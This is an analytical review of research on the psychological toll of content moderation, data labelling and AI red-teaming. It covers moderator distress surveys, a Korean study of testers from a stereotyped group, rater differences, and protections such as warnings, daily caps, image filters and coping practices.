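Earlier surveys did find that moderators with more exposure reported more distress. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. The main measure was the CORE-10, ten questions about distress in the past week, scored from 0 to 40. Of the 188 people who completed it, 53.0% scored above 11, the cutoff between clinical and non-clinical groups; 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression; and 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range. Later papers have quoted each of these figures as the rate of distress, which makes the survey's results look inconsistent.

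Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 3.35 points higher for distress than those who saw it less than monthly, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. When the team added three working conditions to the model, the difference fell to 1.07 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who talked to colleagues about difficult material scored 3.83 points lower, and those who heard how their work helped users scored 3.08 points lower. People who felt bad about taking breaks scored 3.49 points higher. The three conditions together explained a further 23% of the variation in distress, compared with about 3% for exposure.

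Spence and colleagues conclude that supportive colleagues and feedback soften the effect of the content. That is plausible, but their published regressions do not test whether exposure matters less for moderators who have that support. Moderators with the worst queues may also feel unable to take a break, in which case guilt about breaks is one of the ways exposure harms them. The guilt may instead be a symptom, as Spence and colleagues note.

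Recruitment was another weakness, because people traumatised by the job may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, therefore repeated the survey inside one company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Distress was less common there, with 33.75% scoring 13 or more and 24.4% in the moderate-to-severe range. This suggests that the open survey attracted more distressed people, although the company's moderators were also younger, more often male and newer to the job. Their average score of 10.7 was still more than twice a general-population average of 4.7.

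Exposure mattered again, mainly when it was daily. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.49 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.68 points higher than those who saw it less often. The last two groups scored almost the same.

That step does much to reconcile the surveys with Gauthier and colleagues' findings. Their moderators spent an average of three hours or more a day on distressing material, so nearly all of them would have been in the top category of the earlier surveys. Daily exposure may well be worse than occasional exposure, and the difference in effect between two and four hours a day may be too small to detect in samples of this size. Employers cannot conclude from this that hours are unimportant. Sama's annotators worked nine-hour shifts, well beyond what most participants in these studies reported, so a finding about two to four hours cannot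 be applied to them.

Counting hours of exposure per day also does not capture effects that build up over years. Former workers quoted in *Trauma behind the algorithm*, including Daniel Motaung, who sued Meta in Kenya, describe damage that persisted long after they left. Gauthier, Spence and their colleagues surveyed people still in the job, so their results leave out those who had quit because of the content. The main attempt to follow moderators for longer comes from the outsourcing company TaskUs. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), who work at the company, tracked 311 of its moderators. On a scale from 10 to 50, secondary traumatic stress (PTSD-like symptoms from exposure to other people's trauma) averaged 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 after about a year. But only 131 people had a third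 survey, and the researchers could not tell how many of the others had left. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk and offered all of these moderators resilience training, so the study cannot show how they would have fared without it.

### From moderators to people who grade model outputs

The data labelers in Gauthier and colleagues' study were the less exposed comparison group, defined as people who did not expect to see anything distressing. The study therefore doesn't show that labelling is safe in general. An annotator who labels descriptions of rape for a safety filter has the same job title as the comparison group but does work more like the moderators'. The moderators are the closer match for safety raters and the Sama team, while the comparison group is probably the closer match for annotators who grade cooking advice.

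Judging disturbing content does not seem to add to the harm of seeing it. *The role of decision making* (2026) found that people who decided whether images broke the rules fared no worse than people who only looked at them, and in one experiment the passive viewers felt worse. This supports some comparison between moderators and raters, who make different decisions but are both exposed to the material.

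The medium is a bigger obstacle to applying these findings to language-model raters. Moderators in both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples could encounter text, photographs, audio and video, and the paper does not separate the results by medium. Much of a language-model rater's work consists of text, which may be easier to bear but can still cause intrusive images. In a laboratory experiment, *Psychophysiological reactivity, coping behaviour and intrusive memories*, participants had an average of 2.3 intrusive images the day after a traumatic scene in virtual reality, compared with 1.4 after they imagined one from a script. The difference in intrusive thoughts was not significant.

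Some people find written accounts more distressing than video. Police staff interviewed in *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* generally considered video highly distressing, but one detective said that a written account of a child's murder was "probably the worst" because the reader has to imagine the scene. Consistent with this, Gauthier and colleagues found that people in their international sample who habitually think in mental images had more severe PTSD symptoms. They did not find this link among the Americans, and they did not examine whether it was stronger for text.

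Moderators and raters also work under different conditions. Almost all the American moderators worked in a team, as did about half of the international ones. A rater on a crowdsourcing platform usually has no coworkers and no assurance of work next month. If support from coworkers protects people, as Spence and colleagues believe, such raters could suffer more from the same passage than a salaried moderator would. But they may also see far less disturbing material, since an evaluation can be over in an afternoon. Gauthier and colleagues warn that red-teaming, which has its own strains, could carry similar risks, but they did not study red-teamers.

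Self-selection makes it even harder to say how many raters are affected. Gauthier and colleagues told potential participants that the study was about work and mental health, and they do not report how many people received the invitation. Distressed moderators may have been more likely to reply, but others may have been too unwell, or too worried about their employer, to take part. The first effect would raise the measured rate and the second would lower it, and nobody knows which is larger. The questionnaires add uncertainty too. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested psychological measures in related occupations and found serious gaps in the regions where much of this work takes place.

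None of these studies measured the effect of synthetic content. A rater may find a description of torture less upsetting if a model invented it and nobody was hurt. But Gonzalez and Matias point out that people who evaluate AI systems may not know that the material is generated. Even when they do, a vivid passage can resemble something that happened to them. On a strict reading, Criterion A for PTSD in DSM-5 excludes both invented scenes and hate speech without a threat of violence, because it refers to actual or threatened death, injury or sexual violence. A rater could therefore develop nightmares, avoidance and broken sleep from either kind of text and still not qualify for a diagnosis. Hate speech was the most common harmful content in Spence and DeMarco's survey, where 77% of moderators had seen it.

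## A Korean experiment with testers who belong to the targeted group

Red-teamers have to create the material they judge, whereas content moderators judge what someone else has made. To find out whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse, a tester may write as a racist would, encourage the model when it complies, and record how bad the result is. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that the public knows very little about who the testers are or "the psychological costs they bear".

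### Playing the abuser

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this work "interactional labor". The tester plays a malicious person, anticipates a harm the model could do, gets it to produce an example, records it and starts again. Pendse and colleagues compare parts of the job with older occupations. Like testers, actors play cruel characters, therapists have to come to terms with their part in possible harm, conflict photographers record horrors, and moderators review them all day.

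Their central claim is that taking part in something harmful affects people differently from watching it. One reason is moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame people can feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. A tester who adopts the coded language of white supremacists for a week may feel less and less like the person they want to be.

Some of the evidence comes from jobs that involve killing. US veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after adjustment for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. But in both jobs a person or an animal really dies, whereas a red-teamer knows that the other party is a program. Pendse and colleagues therefore turn to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments.

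In the 1960s Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks of rising voltage for wrong answers in a memory test. The volunteers did not know that the stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, and in one version 65% went to the maximum. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the actor with a computer-generated woman, so all 34 participants knew they were hurting nobody. Twenty-three saw and heard her throughout as she complained, demanded to stop and finally slumped forward in silence. The other 11 saw her for a few seconds at the start and then only read her answers as text.

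| | Saw and heard her (23) | Text only (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate before the test | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Average heart rate near the end | 78.0 | 78.7 |

Many of those who saw her behaved as if her pain mattered, even though they knew she was not real. Two tried to help her by stressing the correct word as they read out the options. When she first fell silent near the end, the group that saw her waited a median of 23 seconds before marking the answer wrong, compared with seven seconds in the text group.

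The text group more closely resembles people typing to a chatbot, but the evidence of stress in that group is much weaker. Pendse and colleagues are partly right that these participants also showed significant physiological stress. Their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose around the shocks. Their heart rate rose at the start but had almost returned to its original level by the end, and they did not report significantly more bodily signs of stress afterwards. The text version of the woman also never protested, so we don't know how people would have reacted if she had begged in writing.

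Red-teaming also differs from both versions in that the abuse often comes from the model, and the tester is more of an accomplice. The experiment cannot show lasting harm either, because the shocks took only about ten minutes and the measurements ended soon afterwards.

Red-teamers' own accounts are more direct evidence. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which testers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and a Boston Globe article of January 2024 in which two testers wrote that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". Professional red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said their employers rarely acknowledged the strain, and one felt responsible for the mental harm that colleagues suffered. These accounts make the risk credible, but they cannot show how common such reactions are.

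### Anthropic's early wellbeing survey

Testers seemed much happier in the first large red-teaming project at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 American crowdworkers to make early models "behave badly" and collected 38,961 attempts. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), they concluded from "surveys and informal feedback" that the red-teamers enjoyed the task and did not have significant negative emotions.

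However, the scores they published come from a different task, in which workers read and rated transcripts of other people's attempts. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile, compared with 1.73 for attentive and 1.33 for active. One reviewer wrote, "These tasks are so fun".

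Whether the reviewers' scores are reassuring about red-teaming depends on which task is harder to bear. Ganguli and colleagues thought reviewing might be riskier, so they reserved it for a small group whom they knew better, paid at least $20 an hour and contacted daily through a shared chat channel. If so, red-teamers should have been at least as comfortable as the reviewers. But Pendse and colleagues argue that active participation adds a strain of its own, and if it does, we can learn little about that strain from the reviewers' scores.

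The averages could also hide a few bad experiences. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses is a total of about 15 points, which could come from fifteen responses of 1 or from five responses of 3, close to the top of the scale. The researchers sent the survey by hand through the same chat channel they used to manage the work, and replies were sporadic. People who disliked red-teaming could stop, and many may have, since about 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attempts.

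The red-teamers also chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within their personal limits. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics in a sample that workers later tagged. Of the 115 red-teamers who answered a demographic survey, 82% were white and 82% were heterosexual. Many were therefore probably asking the model for abuse of groups they did not belong to, though nobody could check this because the data were anonymous. A tester who belongs to the targeted group may find the same task much harder.

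### Twenty people from regional universities

In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area. Their graduates face prejudice in hiring, friendship and marriage. Many Koreans see this as fair because admission seems to reward effort alone, although family income and place of residence matter too. An outsider may not recognise a remark about someone's university as discrimination. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited testers with first-hand experience of this stereotype and measured how the work affected them.

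The researchers advertised in two online communities, one for professionals and one for students, and warned that the study might involve offensive content. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, they excluded seven whose answers to a trauma questionnaire showed any sign of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness. They chose 20 people aged 19 to 38, 14 of them women. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour.

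The sessions took place by video call. After a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red-teaming, participants filled in questionnaires about their mood, self-esteem and view of their group. They then spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about regional universities, and answered the same questionnaires again. A breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing followed. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Anyone could stop without losing pay, and one person ended the task ten minutes early.

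Participants made 82 attempts. They rated 52 as successful and 16 as failures, and could not decide about the other 14. The 63% success rate therefore depends partly on what each participant considered harmful.

### Distress, pride and shame

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative affect (unpleasant emotions) | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
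| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge one by the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group and one's place in it) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive affect (pleasant emotions) | No significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

In the study of moderators, Cohen's d compared two groups of people. Here it compares the same people before and after:

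d = average change / standard deviation of the changes = t / √n

For distress, the t-statistic was 4.81 and there were 20 participants, so d = 4.81 / √20 ≈ 1.08. The last two effect sizes in the table come from the same calculation. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that distress rose in about 86% of people, and a d of 0.47 would mean that collective self-esteem fell in about 68%. But d would also be large if almost everyone's distress had risen by about five points on the 100-point scale, so neither number measures how upset people became.

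The evidence is fairly strong for the three increases, but not for the fall in collective self-esteem. When researchers test six outcomes, one may have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides that threshold by six, to about 0.008, and only the p-values for the three increases are below it.

Kim and colleagues emphasize the contrast between group and individual self-esteem, but that contrast is weak. Individual self-esteem also fell slightly, the two effect sizes are not far apart, and a sample of 20 can easily miss a small change. Participants may still have protected their view of themselves, as Kim and colleagues suggest, by treating painful experiences as a contribution to others.

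On the subscales, participants' estimate of how other people see their group fell, and so did their sense of worth as members of it. Their own opinion of the group did not change significantly. This fits what some of them said in the interviews. One participant said that a chatbot learns from society at large, so "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Several concluded that people probably held such views in private.

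Five of the 20 participants (25%) reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. One of the five had a pounding heart and accepted the chatbot's discriminatory statements instead of contesting them. Two felt hurt and tense, and feared that their future might not turn out well. The other two reactions involved exhaustion and shame. The team had offered to arrange professional help for sustained distress, but no participant reported any.

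Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Most said they would gladly take part again. Participants often felt both proud and hurt. One woman found the responses hurtful but was proud that she had succeeded completely. Another participant was angry at how well she had succeeded. When the chatbot refused, some were relieved because they felt it had taken their side. But the one participant who failed at every attempt was ashamed of having tried so often to make it call him inferior.

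A sense of purpose seems to have helped. Participants believed their work would make AI systems fairer to people like them, and some said this made the discomfort worthwhile. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018), which repeated Milgram's experiment in virtual reality, offers some support. In that study, participants who identified more strongly with science were less stressed. They also did more to help the virtual victim and hesitated longer before each shock, so indifference does not explain their lower stress. The professionals in *Organization Matters* may have less of this protection, since their employers gave them little recognition.

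The interviews offer only modest support for the idea that playing the abuser is harmful in itself. One woman hesitated because writing discriminatory requests conflicted with her values, and she felt "a bit guilty" about presenting other people's experiences as her own. Her reaction resembles mild moral injury. Most of the worrying reactions concerned what the chatbot had said about the participants' group and what that implied for their own lives, so being the target may have hurt more than playing the abuser.

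### What lived experience added

The participants based their attempts on discrimination they had experienced, seen or feared. A private tutor, for example, drew on what older students had told him about parents who want only tutors from prestigious universities. One woman said that someone who has not experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions".

The testers' judgments may be more useful to an evaluator than their questions. They objected to insults, but most often to responses that implied graduates of regional universities were inferior, a problem they identified 35 times in 81 responses. They also objected 27 times when a chatbot described inequality as a simple fact of life, sometimes with advice to overcome it through personal effort. A rater who shares these assumptions could easily approve such responses.

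Kim and colleagues did not ask anyone from a Seoul university to rate the same responses, so they cannot show that outsiders would have missed the problems. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study at Google DeepMind, did compare insiders with outsiders. The researchers collected 8,360 conversations in which testers tried to make a model break safety rules. When a conversation targeted a group defined by race or gender, they normally had members of that group rate it, but they also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison.

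| Share of conversations judged to break the rule | Raters from the targeted group | Other raters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Belonging to the targeted group made a clear difference to judgments of hate speech but not of stereotypes, the category closest to the Korean study. With both categories combined, insiders judged 45% of conversations to be violations. For outsiders, the paper gives both 30% and 39% as the combined rate, but neither is consistent with the 41% it reports for each category separately. The real gap is therefore probably about four to six percentage points, not 15.

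Kim and colleagues cite this result as evidence that insiders rate "the same conversation" as more harmful, but only 17% of the conversations had raters from both inside and outside the group. Most of the comparison is between different conversations, so some of the gap could reflect differences in their content.

In their written explanations, insiders more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. The Korean participants also objected to that failure, so people do not need to be insiders to notice it.

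Google researchers also found differences between groups in how people rate AI-generated images. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it. Raters consistently expected more harm to others than they felt themselves, but the size of the gap varied between groups. Some raters are evidently trying to judge on other people's behalf, and a label may depend on whether the question asks them to.

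The case for using insiders is weaker for red-teaming than for rating. Weidinger and colleagues had members of the targeted group make half of the attempts against it, and found that they were no more successful than outsiders. Their testers followed detailed instructions about which rule to break and which group to target, which may have left less room for personal experience than the Korean participants had. Still, given this result, a developer might get much of the benefit of using insiders by asking them to rate conversations that other people have produced. Insiders would still have to read the abuse, but they would not have to prompt the model to produce it.

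### How far the results apply

The Korean session had no control group, so it is unclear which part of it caused the distress. Participants read hostile text that attacked their own group and that they had requested themselves. They also did 45 minutes of demanding work, rating their effort at 8.4 out of 10, which can put people in a bad mood by itself. Two more groups would help to separate these causes. Graduates of Seoul universities could do the same task, and graduates of regional universities could only read finished transcripts. Participants also answered the same questions about stigma twice within a short time, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

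Timing probably made the effects look larger, because participants completed the second set of questionnaires immediately after the task, before the breathing exercise and the debriefing. Kim and colleagues did not survey the participants again days or weeks later. The distress may have passed by the evening, or repeated sessions might add to it, as they fear.

The selection of participants could bias the results in either direction. Screening removed the people most likely to react badly, and the remaining 20 had more supervision than most annotators get. Both would make the task look safer than it is in ordinary work. But the researchers also sought out people with painful memories of the stereotype, who may be more sensitive than a typical graduate.

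But sensitivity is hard to judge in advance. Two participants said beforehand that the stereotype did not make them uncomfortable at all. One was the man who felt ashamed after failing at every attempt, and the other said the whole world seemed to be speaking to her.

Kim and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted who would suffer more. Participants who were happier with their university had smaller increases in distress, with a correlation of −0.45. With only 20 participants, that result is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one. Participants who put in more effort tended to lose more self-esteem, and those who made more successful attempts tended to be better at detecting bias. The researchers treat these correlations as exploratory, and an employer could not safely use them to choose testers.

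The participants had also volunteered for a single session about their own group. Professional red-teamers may have less choice. In *Organization Matters*, one interviewee said that managers had replaced men with women on a project that tested for AI-generated pornography, until women did all the red-teaming.

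## How task designers warn and protect workers

The participants in the Korean study knew that they might see offensive content, and they could stop without losing pay. On a crowdsourcing platform, whether workers get that warning and that option depends largely on the task designer, who chooses the material, writes the instructions and posts the job. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers about what they tell workers and why. Sixteen worked in industry and seven at universities, and all but one lived in the United States. Nineteen had used Prolific, and 17 had used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Hate speech was the most common kind of content in their tasks, and nine designers had asked workers to write adversarial prompts, as red-teamers do. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and each designer described a real task from the first idea to the workers'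 feedback.

### What designers tell workers

The designers had no shared standard for warning workers. One data analyst thought an accurate description of the task was enough. Another designer put "toxicity" and "minority groups" in Mechanical Turk's keyword field, and a third mentioned only "sensitive or controversial material". A few were much more explicit, and one warned that the task could cause fear and depression.

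Most designers decided how much warning workers needed by guessing what the workers could bear. One assumed that workers had already seen similar content and were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works". Another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on a threshold.

Even the word "sensitive" means different things to different task designers. In a follow-up study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) showed mock-ups of warnings and filters to 15 designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees. One designer thought "sensitive" referred to workers' private information, while another thought of Netflix warnings about nudity, violence and drugs. One worker had been upset by a task that carried no warning, probably because its designer saw nothing sensitive in it.

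Designers often discovered only afterwards that a task had harmed workers. In the first study, a worker told one designer that the task had given him PTSD. Another designer noticed that answers became short and vague when the warning was inadequate. Feedback forms can miss the workers who most need them. On one platform, the form appears only at the end of the task, so workers who quit in distress never see it. One designer added a pop-up form that appeared when workers left. Another had stopped asking for feedback, convinced that workers exaggerated their complaints.

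### Why designers hold back

Some designers feared that a clear warning would drive workers away and delay the project. Others feared that it would bias the answers, since a person who expects racism may look for it. One therefore preferred to describe a study of sensitive topics as a survey of opinions about a computer system.

The second fear is reasonable in research on people's first reactions, but much less so in safety evaluation, where raters must read rules about hate speech or self-harm before they start.

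Several designers believed the opposite, that honest warnings build a good reputation and attract attentive workers. Qian and colleagues call disclosure versus data quality a false choice, and point out that little research shows any damage from disclosure. But their interviews don't show a benefit either, because designers on both sides were describing their beliefs. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by posting the same task with and without a warning and comparing sign-ups, drop-outs and labels.

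Many designers felt personally responsible for workers' well-being, but hardly anyone checked what they did. One company had a department that reviewed every task before launch. A designer at another company said there would be "no consequences" for failing to inform workers. University ethics boards had exempted all the academic designers' projects from the stricter rules for research on people. In the follow-up, workers and several designers wanted platforms to hold careless designers to account, though one designer disliked the idea of being "scanned or judged" by software. Platforms often present themselves as neutral marketplaces.

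The designers described their own behaviour. Most worked in universities, research groups or small organisations, so practice at large commercial vendors may be quite different.

### Warnings that workers can afford to act on

A warning protects workers only if they can refuse the task. One designer promised workers that quitting halfway would not count against them, but those who quit lost their pay. A worker in the follow-up found part of a task distressing and said, "I had no option than to complete it".

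Warnings about sensitive content also protect the task designer. One designer included a warning "just in case somebody complains". A platform employee said that asking workers at sign-up whether they accept sensitive content "gives the company or the employer some cover". A worker who needs the money will probably click "yes", and the platform can then treat whatever follows as the worker's own choice.

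Paying workers for the part of a task they complete would reduce this pressure. Several workers asked for this, and one designer thought it reasonable because the partial data would still be useful. A platform executive suggested letting workers either answer a harmful question or do five extra harmless ones for the same pay. That would protect their income, but refusing would still take them extra time. It would also require a supply of harmless work, and one worker said that explicit content was already almost impossible to avoid.

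Higher pay has a similar problem. One worker earned $12.50 an hour for this kind of task, and several workers proposed $30 to $50. Some designers were open to paying more, but one suggested that platforms charge only 2–5% extra. Another feared that a large premium would tempt people who are sensitive to such content to accept the task "without even looking back".

Workers may not know their limits in advance. One realised they never wanted to see anyone injured again only after a task showed them a violent fight. Warnings can also do harm. Qian and colleagues cite research on social media in which some warnings made people more anxious before they saw the content, especially people with a history of trauma.

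Filters let workers hide whole categories of tasks. Three of the 11 workers preferred to decide case by case, because a filter would also hide paid work. Filters also change who does the rating. Prolific lets designers restrict a task to people who have agreed to see sensitive content, but one designer chose not to because they wanted to reach people who would react strongly. Another avoided screening because it could exclude marginalised groups.

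The Google DeepMind comparison described earlier gives a rough idea of how much this matters. For hate speech, raters from the targeted group judged 50% of conversations to be violations, and other raters judged 41%. A panel split equally between the two groups would therefore average 45.5%. If half of the targeted group opted out, the average would fall to 44%, or lower if the strictest raters left first. Still, a designer who needs raters from the targeted group can recruit them openly and pay them well, instead of sending the task to workers who never agreed to see the material.

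### Blurring, greyscale and softened text

Designers can also make the material easier to look at by blurring it to hide detail or showing it in greyscale, since colour tends to make images more arousing. But raters still have to see what is there. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried both methods on live review work at Google and found that blurring made reviewers less accurate. In a later experiment, accuracy fell as the blur got heavier, but not when moderators could control the blur themselves.

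Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, tested software that redraws a photograph as a drawing or a painting. Their 107 participants, mostly journalists and human rights investigators, rated seven negative feelings from 1 to 5 and wrote what they thought each image showed. The table also includes results for greyscale and for hateful text, both explained below it.

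| Change to the material | Effect on mood | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blur | More negative feelings than with the drawing filter | Fell as the blur got heavier; 7 of 107 people could interpret the image |
| Blur that the moderator controls | Less emotional impact | No loss of accuracy or speed |
| Drawing filter | Negative feelings 30% lower than for the original | 104 of 107 could interpret the image |
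| Painting filter | Negative feelings 38% lower than for the original | 87 of 107 could describe the image |
| Greyscale | Less arousal, but furthest from emotionally neutral | – |
| Modified hateful text | No measurable improvement | No loss; moderators caught slightly more hate speech |

The percentages for the two filters understate the benefit because the lowest possible rating is 1. The painting filter reduced the average from 2.32 to 1.44, two thirds of the way to the bottom of the scale. But each filter was tested on a different image in this part of the study, so the figures cannot show which one works best. Saying what a picture shows is also easier than deciding whether it breaks a rule. Many participants would still need to see the original at some point, and some suggested using the filtered version to prepare for it.

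The greyscale result comes from *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025). The paper explains it by suggesting that colour strengthens whatever feeling an image already conveys. But if so, removing colour from a slightly unpleasant image should make it milder, which is the opposite of the result. The original images were only slightly negative on average, so the result may not apply to footage of a killing.

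None of this helps much with text, which is what most raters of language models read. In one experiment, 80 people moderated comments on a fictional news site, some using a tool that modified hateful wording. Those with the tool felt no better and no less tired than the control group, although in interviews they said it had shielded them. Workers' opinions are therefore an uncertain guide to whether a protection works. People who used the tool also rated the comments as less hateful, which would be a serious flaw in an evaluation of how bad outputs are.

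### Daily caps, rotation and breaks

A daily cap on items limits annotators' exposure to harmful content without changing the material. For *STEMTOX*, Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) needed labels for 6,300 memes and gave each annotator no more than 50 a day. They also held daily 15-minute well-being sessions with activities suggested by the World Health Organization. They did not measure whether either precaution helped.

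The cap was strict compared with the workload at Sama, even by the company's own figure of 70 passages a shift. In the first round, 12 annotators shared the memes and each meme needed three labels, so each annotator had about 1,575 memes to label, or 32 days of work. More than three quarters of the memes were toxic, or about 39 on an average day. Each annotator received $40 for the round, which the paper describes as much more than the local minimum wage. If a meme took one minute, that was about $1.50 an hour, or less if the $40 also covered the roughly eight hours of well-being sessions.

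Some indirect evidence supports caps. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 content moderators, data labellers and red-teamers. People who worked with content for more hours a week slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked with it for longer without a break (0.43). Gauthier and colleagues found no such link with daily hours, but few of their moderators spent long days on distressing content. In the AURA survey, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content of all kinds, so harm from long hours may be easier to detect there. However, a correlation cannot show that the hours caused the bad sleep.

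Rotation moves people between disturbing and ordinary work. The argument for it comes mainly from other occupations. Researchers have recommended it for journalists who handle graphic footage, and Pendse and colleagues cite similar advice to give social workers a varied caseload. The surveys of moderators suggest that whole days away from disturbing material could help more than shorter shifts, since distress was clearly higher only among people who saw it daily. However, rotation also exposes more people to the material.

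Pleasant breaks have had mixed results. In *Awe versus aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, with breaks that showed pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes. The researchers concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the pictures' benefit. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* tested six techniques on people moderating video. Two of them, mixing in positive videos and making the harmful ones look like cartoons, significantly reduced negative emotions.

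### Practices from actors, photographers and therapists

Caps and filters are of limited use to red-teamers, who have to think up the harmful material themselves. Pendse and colleagues therefore looked at how people in similar occupations cope.

Actors who play cruel or traumatised characters sometimes have the character's nightmares or mistake the character's thoughts for their own. To prevent this, they "de-role" after a performance by doing something that reminds them who they are outside the role. They also debrief by talking with others about how the role felt. A red-teamer could use a separate alias and chat application for the work and think of the malicious user as someone else. One red-teamer interviewed for AURA kept that distance more simply by working from a prepared list of prompts, which was reassuring because "I didn't come up with this".

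Some conflict photographers think of traumatic images as radiation and monitor their dose. They write down how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, outlook and body, so that they notice when to stop. The signs might include drinking more, missing deadlines, feeling sick or doubting the point of journalism. Before looking at new material, they talk to someone who has seen something similar, and some imagine putting on a protective raincoat. News organisations have appointed staff who know the culture and can spot colleagues in trouble.

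Therapists can become exhausted by seeing one suffering client after another. Some cope by seeing each case as part of a larger effort, and Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers try the same. Employers could help by telling them which safety features resulted from their work. The Korean participants' pride in making chatbots fairer suggests that this might work.

These ideas are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues present them as proposals, untested on red-teamers. Most are cheap, which also makes them attractive to employers who don't want to pay for shorter hours or health insurance. Pendse and colleagues recognise that individual coping has limits and argue for organisational change too. They propose a professional body, similar to the American actors' union, that could bargain for paid debriefing time and arrange health cover for contractors.

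### What workers used and wanted

Zhang and colleagues also asked their 67 respondents which of 17 tools and 23 coping strategies they had, used and found useful. They then interviewed 22 workers and held workshops with 14 to discuss possible improvements. Nearly all the survey respondents had full-time jobs or contracts, so they were better placed than most crowdworkers.

Workers rated controls for the speed of video and audio as the most useful tool, with an average of 4.1 out of 5. They rated disconnecting from work as the most useful way of coping, also at 4.1, ahead of professional support, journaling and distracting activities at 3.9. Those who worked for longer without a break rated blurring as more useful.

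All 67 said they could get professional support, such as therapy, but only 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One interviewee found therapy at work pointless because it excluded problems from outside work. Another said the sessions were not open to vendors' staff. In other research that Pendse and colleagues review, moderators feared that counsellors would report them to their employer, or feared traumatising the counsellors.

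The evidence that counselling works is also weak. In a survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators with access to mental health services were less distressed, but those who used the services were not. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek counselling, so this result does not show that it fails. Moderators who talk to their coworkers tend to be less distressed, so Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former moderators to support red-teamers, who might trust them more than an outside counsellor.

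Workshop participants agreed most strongly with six of the 11 problems the researchers had identified: symptoms caused by the content, poor career prospects, misleading measures of productivity, a lack of specialised tools, too little appreciation and never learning what good their work had done. Moral injury was among the three problems they found least accurate. This is a reason for caution about the claim that moral injury is a central risk of red-teaming, although only one participant described themselves as an AI tester.

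Zhang and colleagues turned these complaints into eight recommendations, including honest job descriptions, continuing training, tools that workers can adjust and a clear career path. Participants mostly worried about how employers would carry these out. One said they would be less likely to attend even a useful career event because it would take time from their required production hours. Another feared that "flexible" support would leave workers to organise it themselves.

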